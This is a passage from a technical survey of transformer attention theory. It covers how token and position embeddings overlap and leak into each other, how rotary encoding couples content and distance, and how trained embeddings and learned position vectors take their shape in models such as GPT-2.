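Their theorem applies to a simplified attention model under strong conditions. The data must satisfy a geometric condition, which holds with high probability. If gradient descent drives the training loss to zero and its path meets explicit regularity conditions, the weights grow logarithmically and converge in direction to the max-margin solution. The theorem identifies the limit of successful training but doesn't prove that training succeeds. The overlaps between context tokens also have random signs and differ from sequence to sequence, unlike those between related words.

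Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, allow the coordinates of the tokens to be correlated. Their tokens are Gaussian vectors with any invertible covariance $\Sigma$, and a network with any number of softmax attention layers learns a fixed linear map. In a very long sequence, the attention average for a query $x$ approaches $\Sigma A^\top x$, which is linear in $x$. The loss of a one-layer network with value matrix $V$ then depends on its weights only through the matrix

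$$V\, \Sigma\, A^\top \Sigma^{1/2} .$$

In the new variables $\tilde V = V \Sigma^{1/2}$ and $\tilde A = \Sigma^{1/2} A\, \Sigma^{1/2}$, this matrix is $\tilde V \tilde A^\top$, which no longer contains the covariance. Goel and colleagues take gradient steps in variables of this kind, which is equivalent to rescaling the gradient in the original variables. They prove that, for one version of the method, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps until it reaches a floor of order $1/n$ for $n$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. All layers train together, and the bound does not worsen with depth.

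This theorem allows more general correlations and depths than the others, but it requires a modified optimizer and a target map with a special positive-definite form. In a small forecasting experiment, the version of the method with a convergence proof had 87.7% lower test error than AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, after the same number of steps. A version without a proof had 98.1% lower error.

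The method also solves a different problem from selection, because attention in Goel and colleagues' task averages over a set of tokens. Only the tokens' covariance matters for that average, and a change of variables can turn it into the identity. Selecting one token depends on its overlap with each of the others, and many of these overlaps remain even after that change.

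## When token and position signals share one space

In a model that adds token and position vectors, the token vectors can overlap with the position vectors, even if each set is orthonormal. When they do, training on content also changes the head's positional preferences.

### How content training creates a positional preference

Let the columns of $E$ be $S$ orthonormal token embeddings and the columns of $P$ be $T$ orthonormal position embeddings. The matrix $B = E^\top P$ holds the inner products between the two sets, so the Gram matrix is

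$$\Gamma = \begin{bmatrix} I & B \\ B^\top & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

Let $R$ be the table of training signals (negative derivatives of the loss) for the token–token logits, and suppose that the signals for the other three blocks are zero. From $A = 0$ this is true of the first step if a separate query attends to a sequence whose positions are interchangeable and whose tokens are too. The Gram-matrix formula then gives

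$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \Gamma \begin{bmatrix} R & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \Gamma = \begin{bmatrix} R & RB \\ B^\top R & B^\top R B \end{bmatrix}.$$

The mixed logits move in proportion to the overlap, and the position–position logits in proportion to its square. For a query token $s$ at position $i$ and a key token $s'$ at position $j$, the four changes add up to

$$(u_s + b_i)^\top R\, (u_{s'} + b_j),$$

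where $u_s$ is the one-hot vector for $s$ and $b_j$ is column $j$ of $B$. Position $j$ therefore acts like a weak mixture of the tokens that its vector overlaps with.

For example, take two tokens, a and b, and a signal that teaches each of them to attend to its own copies. Let the only overlap be 0.2, between a and position 1:

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad RB = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B^\top R B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

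A query token a now gives more attention to position 1 whatever token is there, and a query token b gives it less. If the weights kept growing in this direction to a strength of 5, a query a would split its attention between copies of a at positions 1 and 2 by 73 to 27, and a query b would split its attention between copies of b at those positions by 27 to 73. This would do little harm in Huang and colleagues' lookup task, because all copies have the same label. But the second layer of an induction head has to average over all matching positions, so its estimate would be biased.

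Training on positions changes content scores in the same way. A position–position signal $N$ moves the mixed logits by $BN$ and $NB^\top$, and the token–token logits by $BNB^\top$. If training raises position 2's score for position 1, then with the same $B$ its score for token a rises 20% as fast, wherever a occurs.

### When the leak matters

Later gradient steps can correct a leaked preference that raises the loss. If the token and position vectors are together linearly independent, the head can still represent every logit table it could with $B = 0$. But each singular value $\sigma$ of $B$ gives $\Gamma$ the eigenvalues $1 + \sigma$ and $1 - \sigma$, and the smaller eigenvalue slows the changes that separate a token pattern from the position pattern it resembles. If the width $d$ is less than $S + T$, at least $S + T - d$ singular values equal 1. Some combination of token vectors then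 equals a combination of position vectors, and no key–query matrix can score the two differently.

Small overlaps can add up over many tokens. Suppose that for some query token, 100 key tokens each have a signal of $r$ and another 100 each have a signal of $-r$, and that one position vector has an overlap of magnitude 0.02 with each of them. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the position's score typically changes 0.28 times as fast as a single token's. If the overlaps are positive for all the useful tokens and negative for all the useless ones, the position's score rises four times as fast as any useful token's.

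A nonzero mean token vector has different effects on the key and query sides of the logit. If every token has the same overlap $\beta_j$ with position $j$, then $RB$ and $B^\top R B$ are both zero, because the softmax makes each row of $R$ sum to zero. Content training therefore creates no preference for any key position. On the query side, however, if position 7 learns to attend to position 6, every query token at every position picks up a share $\beta_7$ of that preference. The mean of $S$ orthonormal vectors has length $1/\sqrt S$, which limits this share to about 3% for 1,000 tokens, but token vectors that are not orthogonal can have a much longer mean.

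The leak can also last if some tokens occur more often at some positions than others. If token a almost always occurs at position 1, then "attend to a" and "attend to position 1" produce nearly the same attention on the training data, and the loss hardly penalizes a mixture of the two. Such data can also send signals to the mixed blocks directly, even with $B = 0$. The amount of data also matters. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a high-dimensional model with added position vectors, the global minimum of the loss switches sharply from positional to semantic attention as the training set grows.

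### What concatenation leaves out

Concatenation makes $B$ zero whatever the vectors are, because tokens and positions use separate coordinates, so no leak can occur in the disentangled transformer that Nichani and colleagues analyze. Unless its rows were all equal, a nonzero $B$ would also break the symmetry between tokens that their proof uses, because relabelling the tokens permutes the rows of $B$.

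In sparse token selection, adding the vectors would change the task itself. Suppose that Wang and colleagues had added a one-hot position vector of the same width to each Gaussian token instead of concatenating the two, and that the head compared the query with the keys at strength $C$. The score of position $j$ would be

$$C\,p_y^\top (p_j + g_j) = C\,\big(\mathbf 1[j \in y] + p_y^\top g_j\big).$$

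The last term is Gaussian noise with variance $q$. For three named positions, its standard deviation is 1.7, while being named adds only 1 to a position's score. A larger $C$ scales both equally, so the head would still often select the wrong positions. Longer position vectors would improve the scores but worsen a second problem. Because the tokens fill the whole space, a value matrix that removes the position vectors from the output also removes part of the tokens.

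### Architectures that separate the signals

Some language models from 2020 kept content and position apart inside the attention layer. The model of Ke and colleagues gives words and positions their own query and key matrices. In the first layer, inner products between word and position vectors then no longer enter the updates, so the leak through $B$ disappears even if the vectors overlap. Their ablations separate the effects of three changes:

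| Model | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| BERT with added position vectors | 82.96 |
| Separate matrices, all four terms of the logit | 83.64 |
| Separate matrices, mixed terms removed | 83.81 |
| The same, with special treatment of the classification symbol | 84.47 |

Separate matrices account for 0.68 points of the gain, and removing the mixed terms for only 0.17. This is consistent with the idea that sharing one matrix hurts performance more than the mixed terms do. However, the models with separate matrices also feed the position vectors directly into every layer, which could explain part of the 0.68. The full model trained faster, reaching 83.33 after 30% of the usual steps. Separation also made the positional part easy to read, and Ke and colleagues found some heads that attend to previous positions and others that attend to the next ones.

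DeBERTa, a model by He and colleagues, represents content and relative position with separate vectors and keeps the mixed content–position terms. Removing either mixed term lowered the base model's accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark, from 71.7% to between 69% and 70%. On MNLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, accuracy fell by at most half a point. The mixed terms therefore seem useful when positions are relative, and a proof that sets them to zero excludes something that trained models use.

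He and colleagues used the same projection matrices for content and position in their largest model to save parameters, after finding that this did not hurt smaller models. The content and position vectors stay separate, but a change to the shared matrices affects both. By the Gram-matrix formula, the leak can therefore return wherever content and position vectors overlap.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), the method in gpt-oss and many other current models, has no position vectors at all. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and, at position $i$, rotates pair $m$ by the angle $i\,\omega_m$. Only the difference between two rotations affects an inner product, so the logit is

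$$q^\top \mathcal R^{\,j-i}\, k = \sum_m |q_m|\,|k_m| \cos\!\big((j-i)\,\omega_m + \phi_{k,m} - \phi_{q,m}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the rotation for one step, and $|q_m|$ and $\phi_{q,m}$ are the length and angle of the query's $m$-th pair before rotation. There is no matrix $B$ and no position–position block. But the angles $\phi$ come from the content, so the tokens influence which distance scores highest, as Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*. With a single frequency of one radian per position, a key whose angle exceeds the query's by 1 radian scores highest one position back, and a key whose angle exceeds it by 2 radians scores highest two positions back.

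For a purely positional rule, the logit therefore must not depend on content. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) construct a previous-position head by making all keys identical and setting every query to that shared key vector rotated by one step. They find heads that closely resemble this construction in Google's language model Gemma 7B. They also prove that a head without positional encoding cannot follow the previous-position rule, since two copies of the same token would have the same key.

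Orthonormal token vectors allow identical keys in the first layer, because a matrix can map linearly independent vectors to any outputs. If the token vectors sum to zero, their keys do too, so the keys can be identical only if they are all zero. Musat and colleagues assume that the vectors for their common tokens sum to zero. Without a bias term, a rotary model whose whole vocabulary had this property could not form a purely positional first-layer head. To form one, a rotary model needs the nonzero mean that spreads positional preferences in an additive model.

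RoPE also couples the training of different distances. Suppose that all keys are the same vector $k$ and only the query vector trains. A unit signal for distance $r$ changes the query by $\mathcal R^{\,r} k$, and therefore changes the logit at distance $r'$ by

$$k^\top \mathcal R^{\,r'-r}\, k = \sum_m |k_m|^2 \cos\!\big((r'-r)\,\omega_m\big).$$

If all pairs have equal length, this is the similarity between sinusoidal position vectors from the previous section, up to scale. Neighboring distances then have an overlap of about 0.97, and orthonormal token embeddings do not reduce it. Using only the fastest frequency lowers the overlap between neighbors to 0.54 but raises the overlap between distances six apart to 0.96. Using a few fast frequencies together avoids both problems. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma's positional heads rely mostly on the fastest frequencies, while most other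 heads rely more on slow ones. With slow frequencies, the match between two tokens changes less as the distance between them grows.

Even so, RoPE helps training to start. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, measure a head's positional bias as a weighted sum of its attention weights, with coefficients that sum to zero for each query. On a sequence of identical tokens, the query and key gradients are zero without positional encoding, but a nontrivial head with RoPE has a nonzero gradient for some positional bias. They also prove that, if the initial token embeddings differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$, the positional bias of a model without positional encoding and the gradients of that bias are at most of order $\varepsilon$ in every layer, with high probability. At initialization, the gradients toward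 attention to the previous position were larger with RoPE than without it in every layer they compared.

If only some of the coordinates are rotated, the others carry only content. When Barbero and colleagues stopped rotating the slowest quarter of the frequencies in a 2-billion-parameter model, its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) improved slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports that rotating as little as 10% of the dimensions can match full RoPE in convergence and final loss, depending on the architecture and sequence length. Rotating almost none of them slowed training and could cause sudden jumps in the loss.

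### When coupling helps and when it hurts

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the coupling between content and distance with a task that gives the model a string, one of its characters and an offset, and asks for the character at that offset from the given one. RoPE reached 11% accuracy. A variant called PoPE, in which the content sets the lengths of the pairs but not their angles, reached 95%.

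The gain in language modeling was much smaller. Perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 at 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million. Removing the content angles may not be the main reason for this gain. PoPE passes queries and keys through a smooth function that makes them positive. Replacing that function with ReLU still keeps content from affecting the angles, but it raised the smaller model's perplexity back to 21.55.

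Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, found a task where the coupling helps. They divide positional schemes into additive ones, which add a positional term to the logits, and multiplicative ones such as RoPE, which multiply the content terms by a function of distance. Their six-layer models had to find two trigger words in a sequence and classify the distance between them. Models with RoPE learned this fastest and reached the highest test accuracy of the six schemes compared. The two results are compatible because Gu and colleagues' task depends on distances between particular words, whereas Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' task requires the same offset to work from any character.

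In the rotary model, one first-layer head handled nearly all the positional processing. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. Gu and colleagues call this the "single-head deposit pattern". It did not appear when the rotary model only had to count trigger words. Adding absolute position vectors to the input spread positional processing across the first layer, but the pattern returned in deeper layers.

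They also tried multi-head latent attention, a design from the company DeepSeek in which every head has both rotated and unrotated coordinates:

| Positional scheme | Accuracy on distances | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE on all coordinates | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| Rotated and unrotated coordinates | 88.3% | 97.4% |
| No positional encoding | 3.5% | 77.7% |

With both kinds of coordinates, no single head was indispensable. The model gave up some accuracy on distances and gained far more on counting.

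Gu and colleagues attribute the concentration to the gradients. Under their theorem, one head's advantage in gradient signal grows exponentially as the signal passes back toward the first layer, provided that each layer changes gradients only moderately and a sufficiently strong learning signal already exists. This plausibly explains early training, but the theorem doesn't track the weights to convergence, so it doesn't prove that a single head ends up performing the computation.

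### Which proofs carry over

None of the position-selection proofs apply directly to rotary models. Wang and colleagues' query contains the vectors of the named positions, and RoPE has no position vectors. Shifting the whole sequence also leaves every attention logit in a rotary model unchanged, so absolute positions would have to enter the input in some other way.

Nichani and colleagues compare the gradients of individual position–position entries. A first-layer rotary head has no such entries, and its scores depend only on the two tokens and their distance. It therefore cannot represent an irregular set of parents, such as one where position 7 depends on position 2 and position 8 depends on position 5. If every parent is the previous position, a rotary head can represent the rule, but signals for other distances also change the parent's logit, so that logit may not grow fastest.

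Musat and colleagues' setting is closer to a rotary model. Their matrix for "one position back" rotates sinusoidal vectors by one step, just as $\mathcal R$ rotates keys, and their proof relies on the same invariance to shifts. But the proof applies to a merged key–query matrix acting on inputs with separate token and position parts. In a rotary model, the rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so a similar theorem would need a new set of basis matrices.

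RoPE also affects proofs about content. In Huang and colleagues' lookup, a matching feature gets the same score wherever it occurs, whereas with RoPE the score also depends on distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with one rotary frequency cannot keep nearly all its attention on a target token in an arbitrarily long context. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that conventional RoPE can impair performance on tasks that require access to distant context regardless of position.

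Tarzanagh and colleagues' local theorem still applies to a single trainable query vector at a fixed position, because it allows any fixed set of keys, including the rotated ones.

The language model T5 also has a practical counterpart to the free positional logits in Yüksel and colleagues' regression model. It adds one trainable number per distance to the logit, with all large distances sharing a single number, and a signal at one distance does not directly change the number for another. For distances, this gives the same separation as one-hot vectors without position embeddings. But separation can be slow to train. When Ke and colleagues gave every pair of absolute positions its own free score, as one-hot position vectors would with a merged matrix, training converged much more slowly than in their baseline models.

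## When the embeddings are trained too

In nearly all the theorems so far, the embeddings stay fixed while attention trains. Language models train both, so tokens and positions that start out orthogonal may not stay orthogonal. Some parts of the loss make vectors more similar and others push them apart.

### One gradient step on the token vectors

The most explicit proof with trained token vectors is in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues study one attention head that sorts sequences into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. As in Tarzanagh and colleagues' model, the head has one trainable query vector $\theta$ and a fixed readout $v$, but here the token vectors train too. The vector $\theta$ is the embedding of a special classification token, $v$ has length one, and the output for a sequence of $T$ tokens is

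$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, e_{s_i}^\top v, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top e_{s_i})}{\sum_j \exp(\theta^\top e_{s_j})} .$$

The model has no position embeddings, so token order makes no difference. The token vectors and $\theta$ start as independent Gaussian vectors of length close to one, which are nearly orthogonal if the dimension $d$ is large.

Differentiating the output with respect to one token's vector gives

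$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_s} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = s} w_i \Big( v + (e_s^\top v - f)\,\theta \Big).$$

The first part changes what the token contributes to the output, and the second changes how much attention it receives. At the start, $e_s^\top v$ and $f$ are both of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the second part is negligible. Attention is also nearly uniform, with $w_i \approx 1/T$. Averaging over $n$ training sequences with the logistic loss then gives Lemma 4.1. After one step of size $\eta_0$,

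$$e_s^{(1)} = e_s^{(0)} + \frac{\eta_0}{2}\,\alpha_s\, v + \text{error}, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\#\{s \text{ in positive sequences}\} - \#\{s \text{ in negative sequences}\}}{nT} .$$

The query vector barely moves in this step. With high probability, the error has length at most $11\,\eta_0\, d^{-1/4}$, but this bound is loose. For a word that makes up 1% of all tokens and occurs only in positive sequences, the bound is smaller than the shift only when $d$ exceeds about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

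Every token moves along the same direction $v$, and this makes the vectors correlated. Suppose the initial vectors are orthonormal and orthogonal to $v$, and write $c_s = \eta_0 \alpha_s / 2$ for the shift of token $s$. After the step, two tokens have cosine similarity

$$\frac{c_s\, c_{s'}}{\sqrt{(1 + c_s^2)(1 + c_{s'}^2)}} .$$

If both shifts equal 1, the similarity is 0.5, and if both equal 3, it is 0.9. Two words that predict opposite labels have a negative similarity. Only words with $\alpha_s = 0$, which occur equally often with both labels, stay orthogonal to the rest.

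### Which tokens the head selects

In the main theorem, the token vectors freeze after the first step and only $\theta$ continues to train, by gradient flow. Theorem 4.3 assumes that each sequence contains exactly one informative token, which never occurs with the opposite label, and that all its other tokens have $\alpha_s = 0$. It also requires the first step to have size $\eta_0 \ge 4n^2T^2$.

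The length of $\theta$ then grows without bound. If its direction converges, the limiting direction selects every informative token and is the max-margin direction for the tokens it selects, as in the theory for fixed vectors. Under the theorem, irrelevant tokens can still tie with the informative ones. A further lemma rules out ties when the max-margin vector that selects only informative tokens is shorter than every alternative by a constant factor.

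The huge first step makes the wrong selections unreachable because it produces the low initial loss that the theorem for diagonal query and key matrices has to assume. An informative token that occurs only once has $|\alpha_s| = 1/(nT)$, so its shift has size at least $2nT$. Even uniform attention then gives an output with the correct sign and a size of at least about $2n$, and the loss is about $e^{-2n}$. A head that ignored the informative token in one sequence would have an average loss of about $\log 2 / n$. For ten sequences, the two losses are about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and 0.07.

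For $n = T = 10$, the shifts are at least 200, and two informative tokens have a similarity of about $0.99998$ or $-0.99998$. But the head can't use the shared direction to select them, because it has to give high scores to both positive and negative tokens, whose components along $v$ have opposite signs. Wu and colleagues therefore expect the max-margin vector to be nearly orthogonal to $v$ and close to the sum of the selected tokens' initial vectors. The head tells tokens apart by their random, nearly orthogonal initial parts, which are now about 1/200 of each informative vector's length.

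To control the errors, the theorem requires

$$d \ge (88\,\eta_0^2 + 111\,\eta_0 + 2)^8 .$$

For ten sequences of ten tokens, the theorem requires a step size of 40,000 and therefore more than $10^{89}$ dimensions. Even two sequences of two tokens require more than $10^{44}$. The theorem thus starts with random vectors, rather than exactly orthogonal ones, but their overlaps are practically zero.

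Training embeddings can also work in fewer dimensions. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) proves that a model learns to predict the next token accurately when its two embeddings are trained jointly from a random Gaussian initialization, in a dimension that grows more slowly than the vocabulary. The model has no attention and predicts the next token from the current one alone. The training method adds weight decay and random perturbations to gradient descent.

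### Film and restaurant reviews

Wu and colleagues also trained all the parameters together until convergence, on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and a similar amount of text from Yelp. A word's overlap with $v$ closely followed how much more often it occurred in positive than negative reviews. Its overlap with $\theta$ followed the absolute value of this difference. The same patterns appeared in a two-layer model with a skip connection and normalization, which reached a loss of about $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-1}$ for one layer.

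The theorem does not cover the overlap with $\theta$, because its token vectors have stopped training by the time attention matters. The gradient formula above explains the overlap. Once a useful word contributes more to the correct output than the average token in its sequence, the second part of the gradient pushes its vector along $\theta$. This happens for words of both classes, so joint training gives useful words two shared directions, one that separates the classes and one that marks words as worth attending to.

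*Context Staircase* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to attention models that start from small weights. It splits the part of the embedding gradient that comes from the labels into value, key and query contributions. In the formula above, the $v$ part is the value contribution and the $\theta$ part is the key contribution.

### Words with the same successors

A language model has one output vector $o_j$ for every possible next token $j$, where the classifier had only $v$. Suppose the model scores next tokens by $o_j^\top e_i$ and initially predicts all $S$ of them with equal probability. The first gradient step then moves the vector of token $i$ in the direction

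$$\sum_j B_{ij}\, o_j, \qquad B_{ij} = P(i)\left( P(j \mid i) - \frac1S \right),$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $P(j \mid i)$ is the probability that $j$ follows it. Two words with the same successors move in the same direction. If each has four equally likely successors, of which they share three, and the output vectors are orthonormal, the two changes have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in a large vocabulary.

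The same matrix $B$ appears in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026), where Im, Oh and colleagues analyze the start of training on natural text. Their attention-only transformer can have several layers, and all of its matrices train together from very small weights. But its input tokens are fixed one-hot vectors, and it represents position only by a trainable number for each distance between tokens. They approximate each weight matrix by the leading term of its gradient. The output matrix is close to a multiple of $B$ and grows in proportion to training time $t$. The value matrices grow like $t^2$, and the key–query matrices and position numbers grow like $t^4$.

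The columns of the output matrix are the output vectors of the tokens, so their Gram matrix is approximately a multiple of $B^\top B$. Im and colleagues call this the interchangeability mapping, because its entries are large for frequent tokens that follow the same words. In a corpus of children's stories, it linked "they" with "she" and "he", and "happy" with "sad" and "excited". The output vectors therefore become correlated almost immediately, even though the input vectors are exactly orthogonal and never change.

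The theorem covers only the start of training. The number of steps times the learning rate must stay below both $5/(8\sqrt T)$ and $1/(12L)$ for $L$ layers. Im and colleagues tested it on a three-layer model with 3,000 words, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, where this limit allows only five steps. The predictions stayed accurate for much longer, and the cosine similarity between predicted and trained weights never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as large, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, by which point the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

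They also examined Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with learned embeddings, many heads and additional nonlinear layers. They compared the correlations between tokens in its weights and activations with the correlations that the theory predicts from web text. Early in training, the two agreed very strongly for the token representations in every layer and for the attention weights in all layers except the first. The model later drifted from the predictions, beginning with the earlier layers.

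### Features that share a head

Attention can also make vectors more orthogonal. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model in which every token is a sum of features, where each feature is a direction that represents one concept. The model has 20 features in 10 dimensions and has to reconstruct which features each token contains. Without an attention head, the features form ten pairs of opposite vectors, one pair per dimension.

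They then added a head that has to attend whenever the query contains one particular feature and the key contains another. After training, these two features were orthogonal to all the others. The same happened with 100 features, 40 of which mattered to the head, in 50 dimensions. The features also lined up with the singular vectors of the key–query matrix, which are the orthogonal directions that the matrix compares.

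The number of dimensions limits this separation. For 100 vectors in 50 dimensions, the trace argument behind the Welch bound shows that the squared cosines between a vector and all the others must sum to at least 1 on average. If 40 features that the head uses become exactly orthogonal to everything else, the other 60 share the remaining 10 dimensions and overlap more with one another, with an average sum of at least 5.

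The reconstruction task matters here because it penalizes overlap. Franco and colleagues consider two pairs of features with a fixed key–query matrix and an explicit penalty proportional to the squared overlap of the two key features. They prove that if some arrangement has both the lowest attention loss and zero overlap, then every optimal arrangement has zero overlap. The result follows almost directly from the penalty, and it concerns the minimum of the loss, not the path gradient descent takes. Real language models have no such explicit term, though they may need to keep features distinguishable for other reasons.

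Features in a real model were much less evenly spread. Franco and colleagues studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model, taking 24,576 candidate features for each layer from a separate network that decomposes GPT-2's activations. If the features were spread evenly, every direction would hold the same share of their total squared length. The most crowded direction held 11 to 56 times that share, depending on the layer. When the researchers froze similarly uneven features in the toy model and trained only the head, the features still matched the head's singular vectors with an average cosine similarity above 0.75.

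Greater width may not remove such overlaps. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits language models' word representations into one component for the word's class and one for the individual word. The two are nearly orthogonal, but their small overlap is 3.9 to 13.0 times what chance would produce, and it becomes more pronounced in wider models. The components did become orthogonal in a small artificial learner once the network was wide enough, but the language-model result weakens the argument that orthogonality is the limit of a very wide transformer.

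### When attention aligns vectors and when it separates them

The Gram matrix itself has a training equation. Let $R = -\,\partial L/\partial M$ be the table of training signals for the logit table $M = U^\top A\, U$. If the embeddings $U$ follow gradient flow, the part of their motion that comes through these logits changes the Gram matrix by

$$\frac{d\Gamma}{dt} = R M^\top + M R^\top + R^\top M + M^\top R .$$

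The first two terms compare vectors as queries and the last two compare them as keys. On the query side, the entry for $a$ and $b$ is

$$\sum_k \big( R_{ak} M_{bk} + M_{ak} R_{bk} \big).$$

It is positive if training pushes $a$ toward the keys that $b$ already selects. Queries therefore become more similar if they learn to select the same keys and move apart if they learn to select different ones. Attention has no effect on the overlaps while $M = 0$, so it starts to change them only after its logits have begun to grow.

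For position vectors, the result depends on how narrowly the rule focuses attention. When each position must attend to the previous one, no two positions have the same target, so training pushes the vectors slightly apart. If each position must instead attend equally to the two before it, neighboring queries share one of their two targets. With a long sequence and orthonormal starting vectors, the inner product of two neighbors then rises half as fast as their squared lengths. A rule that spreads attention over nearby positions therefore makes neighboring vectors similar.

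The evidence for the different effects varies in strength:

| What training rewards | Effect on the vectors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens predict the same label | They align | Wu and colleagues prove it for one step |
| Two tokens follow the same words | Their output vectors align | Im and colleagues prove it for early training |
| Two queries select the same keys | They align | The calculation above |
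| Two queries select different keys | They separate | The calculation above |
| A head uses some features, and overlap carries a penalty | Those features separate | Toy experiments and a theorem about the minimum by Franco and colleagues |

A real loss combines these effects, and no theorem determines the balance for a full language model.

### The shape of learned position vectors

In trained language models, position vectors are strongly correlated with one another. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, examined four models that were common at the time. They averaged a layer's activations at each position over thousands of texts and subtracted the overall mean, which leaves a vector for the effect of position. Averaging over positions instead gives a vector for each text, which they call its context. The results on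 web text, averaged over layers, were:

| Model | Estimated rank of the position vectors | Size relative to the activations | Overlap of position and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Orthonormal vectors for 128 positions would have rank 128. If 128 unit vectors lie in 11 dimensions, their root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.29, compared with 0.04 for random vectors at GPT-2's width of 768. The overlaps between trained position vectors also change smoothly with distance, and the vectors trace a curve that often looks like a spiral. Slow frequencies dominate this curve even more than the usual sinusoidal code, so neighboring positions have very similar vectors.

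GPT-2's position vectors start as random values that are nearly orthogonal, so the correlation between them comes from training on text. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, showing that sinusoidal codes are approximately optimal for text whose statistics vary smoothly with position. The calculation for broad attention rules is consistent with this. Song and Zhong found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the score was highest at the current position for most queries. When the position vectors vary smoothly, such a head also gives high scores to nearby positions.

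The shape of the trained position vectors depends on the data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers written as strings of digits, its position vectors had abrupt breaks. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for about half of the structure in the vectors' overlaps, compared with more than 99% for GPT-2. When numbers are added, a digit's role can change completely from one place to the next, so the model needs to treat neighboring positions differently. Tasks with irregular parents, like those of Nichani and colleagues, may well have a similar effect.

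The assumption that position vectors are orthogonal is therefore wrong for language models that learn these vectors from text. It could still be fairly accurate at the start of training, when the vectors are random, but the proofs require it to hold until convergence.

### A circuit in fewer dimensions than positions

A transformer can learn a precise rule even when its position vectors are correlated. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, compared one-hot and learned embeddings on a task where each token depends on the token $k$ places earlier. The lag $k$ changes from sequence to sequence, but the transition probabilities stay the same. The model has to infer the lag from the sequence and then copy from that many places back.

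The paper constructs a three-layer disentangled transformer that solves the task. The first layer compares each token with the candidates at every possible lag and attends to each candidate in proportion to how likely the transition is. The second layer collects these probabilities over the whole sequence. The third attends to the position at the lag with the highest average probability. The construction relies on one-hot position vectors to store the probabilities. When the first layer copies the candidates' position vectors, each probability ends up in its own coordinate, so later layers can read it separately.

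With 5 tokens and 128 positions, this model starts with 133 coordinates. For three possible lags, its three layers have one, three and one heads, and its state grows to 2,128 coordinates. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with learned embeddings and states of only 64 or 128 coordinates. With 64 coordinates, the 128 position vectors cannot all be mutually orthogonal. These models still matched the construction's accuracy, which matched that of choosing the lag by maximum likelihood. In a test with lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention patterns in the first and third layers were almost identical to the constructed ones. Those in the second layer differed somewhat but had a similar diagonal structure.

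The agreement was weaker when the second layer had only one head. For lags of 1, 2 and 3, the one-head construction can use only about 42 of the 125 available transitions, because using more would mix the probabilities for different lags. Trained one-head models predicted better than this construction, so they must combine the evidence more efficiently, but D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how. In models with five possible lags and too few heads, the first and third layers still looked as expected, but the second layer seemed to store several pieces of information on top of one another.

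These experiments suggest that models often still learn the readable rule without orthogonal vectors, but the paper does not prove that training finds the circuit. However, the one-head models show that gradient descent can find a better solution than the readable one, in which case a proof about the readable solution would describe the wrong algorithm.

### Position and content in GPT-2

The other half of the assumption, that positions are orthogonal to content, is much closer to the truth in models that add position vectors. In GPT-2 and BERT, Song and Zhong measured overlaps of about 0.05 between position and context, against a baseline of about 0.1 for random vectors. The overlaps were above this baseline in BLOOM and Llama 2, which add no position vectors to the input and in which position makes up a smaller part of the activations.

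The measurement has limits. The paper describes the overlap once as an average and once as a maximum, so the comparison with the baseline is uncertain. A context vector is the mean over a whole text, so it carries little information about individual words. Subtracting the overall mean also removes the direction that spreads positional preferences across all query tokens in the earlier calculation of leakage between content and position.

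*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), a later study by Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, examines the embeddings directly. It splits the attention logits of GPT-2's first layer into six terms. Four pair the query's token or position with the key's token or position. The other two come from the constant bias GPT-2 adds to its queries, and they give each key token and each key position a score that doesn't depend on the query.

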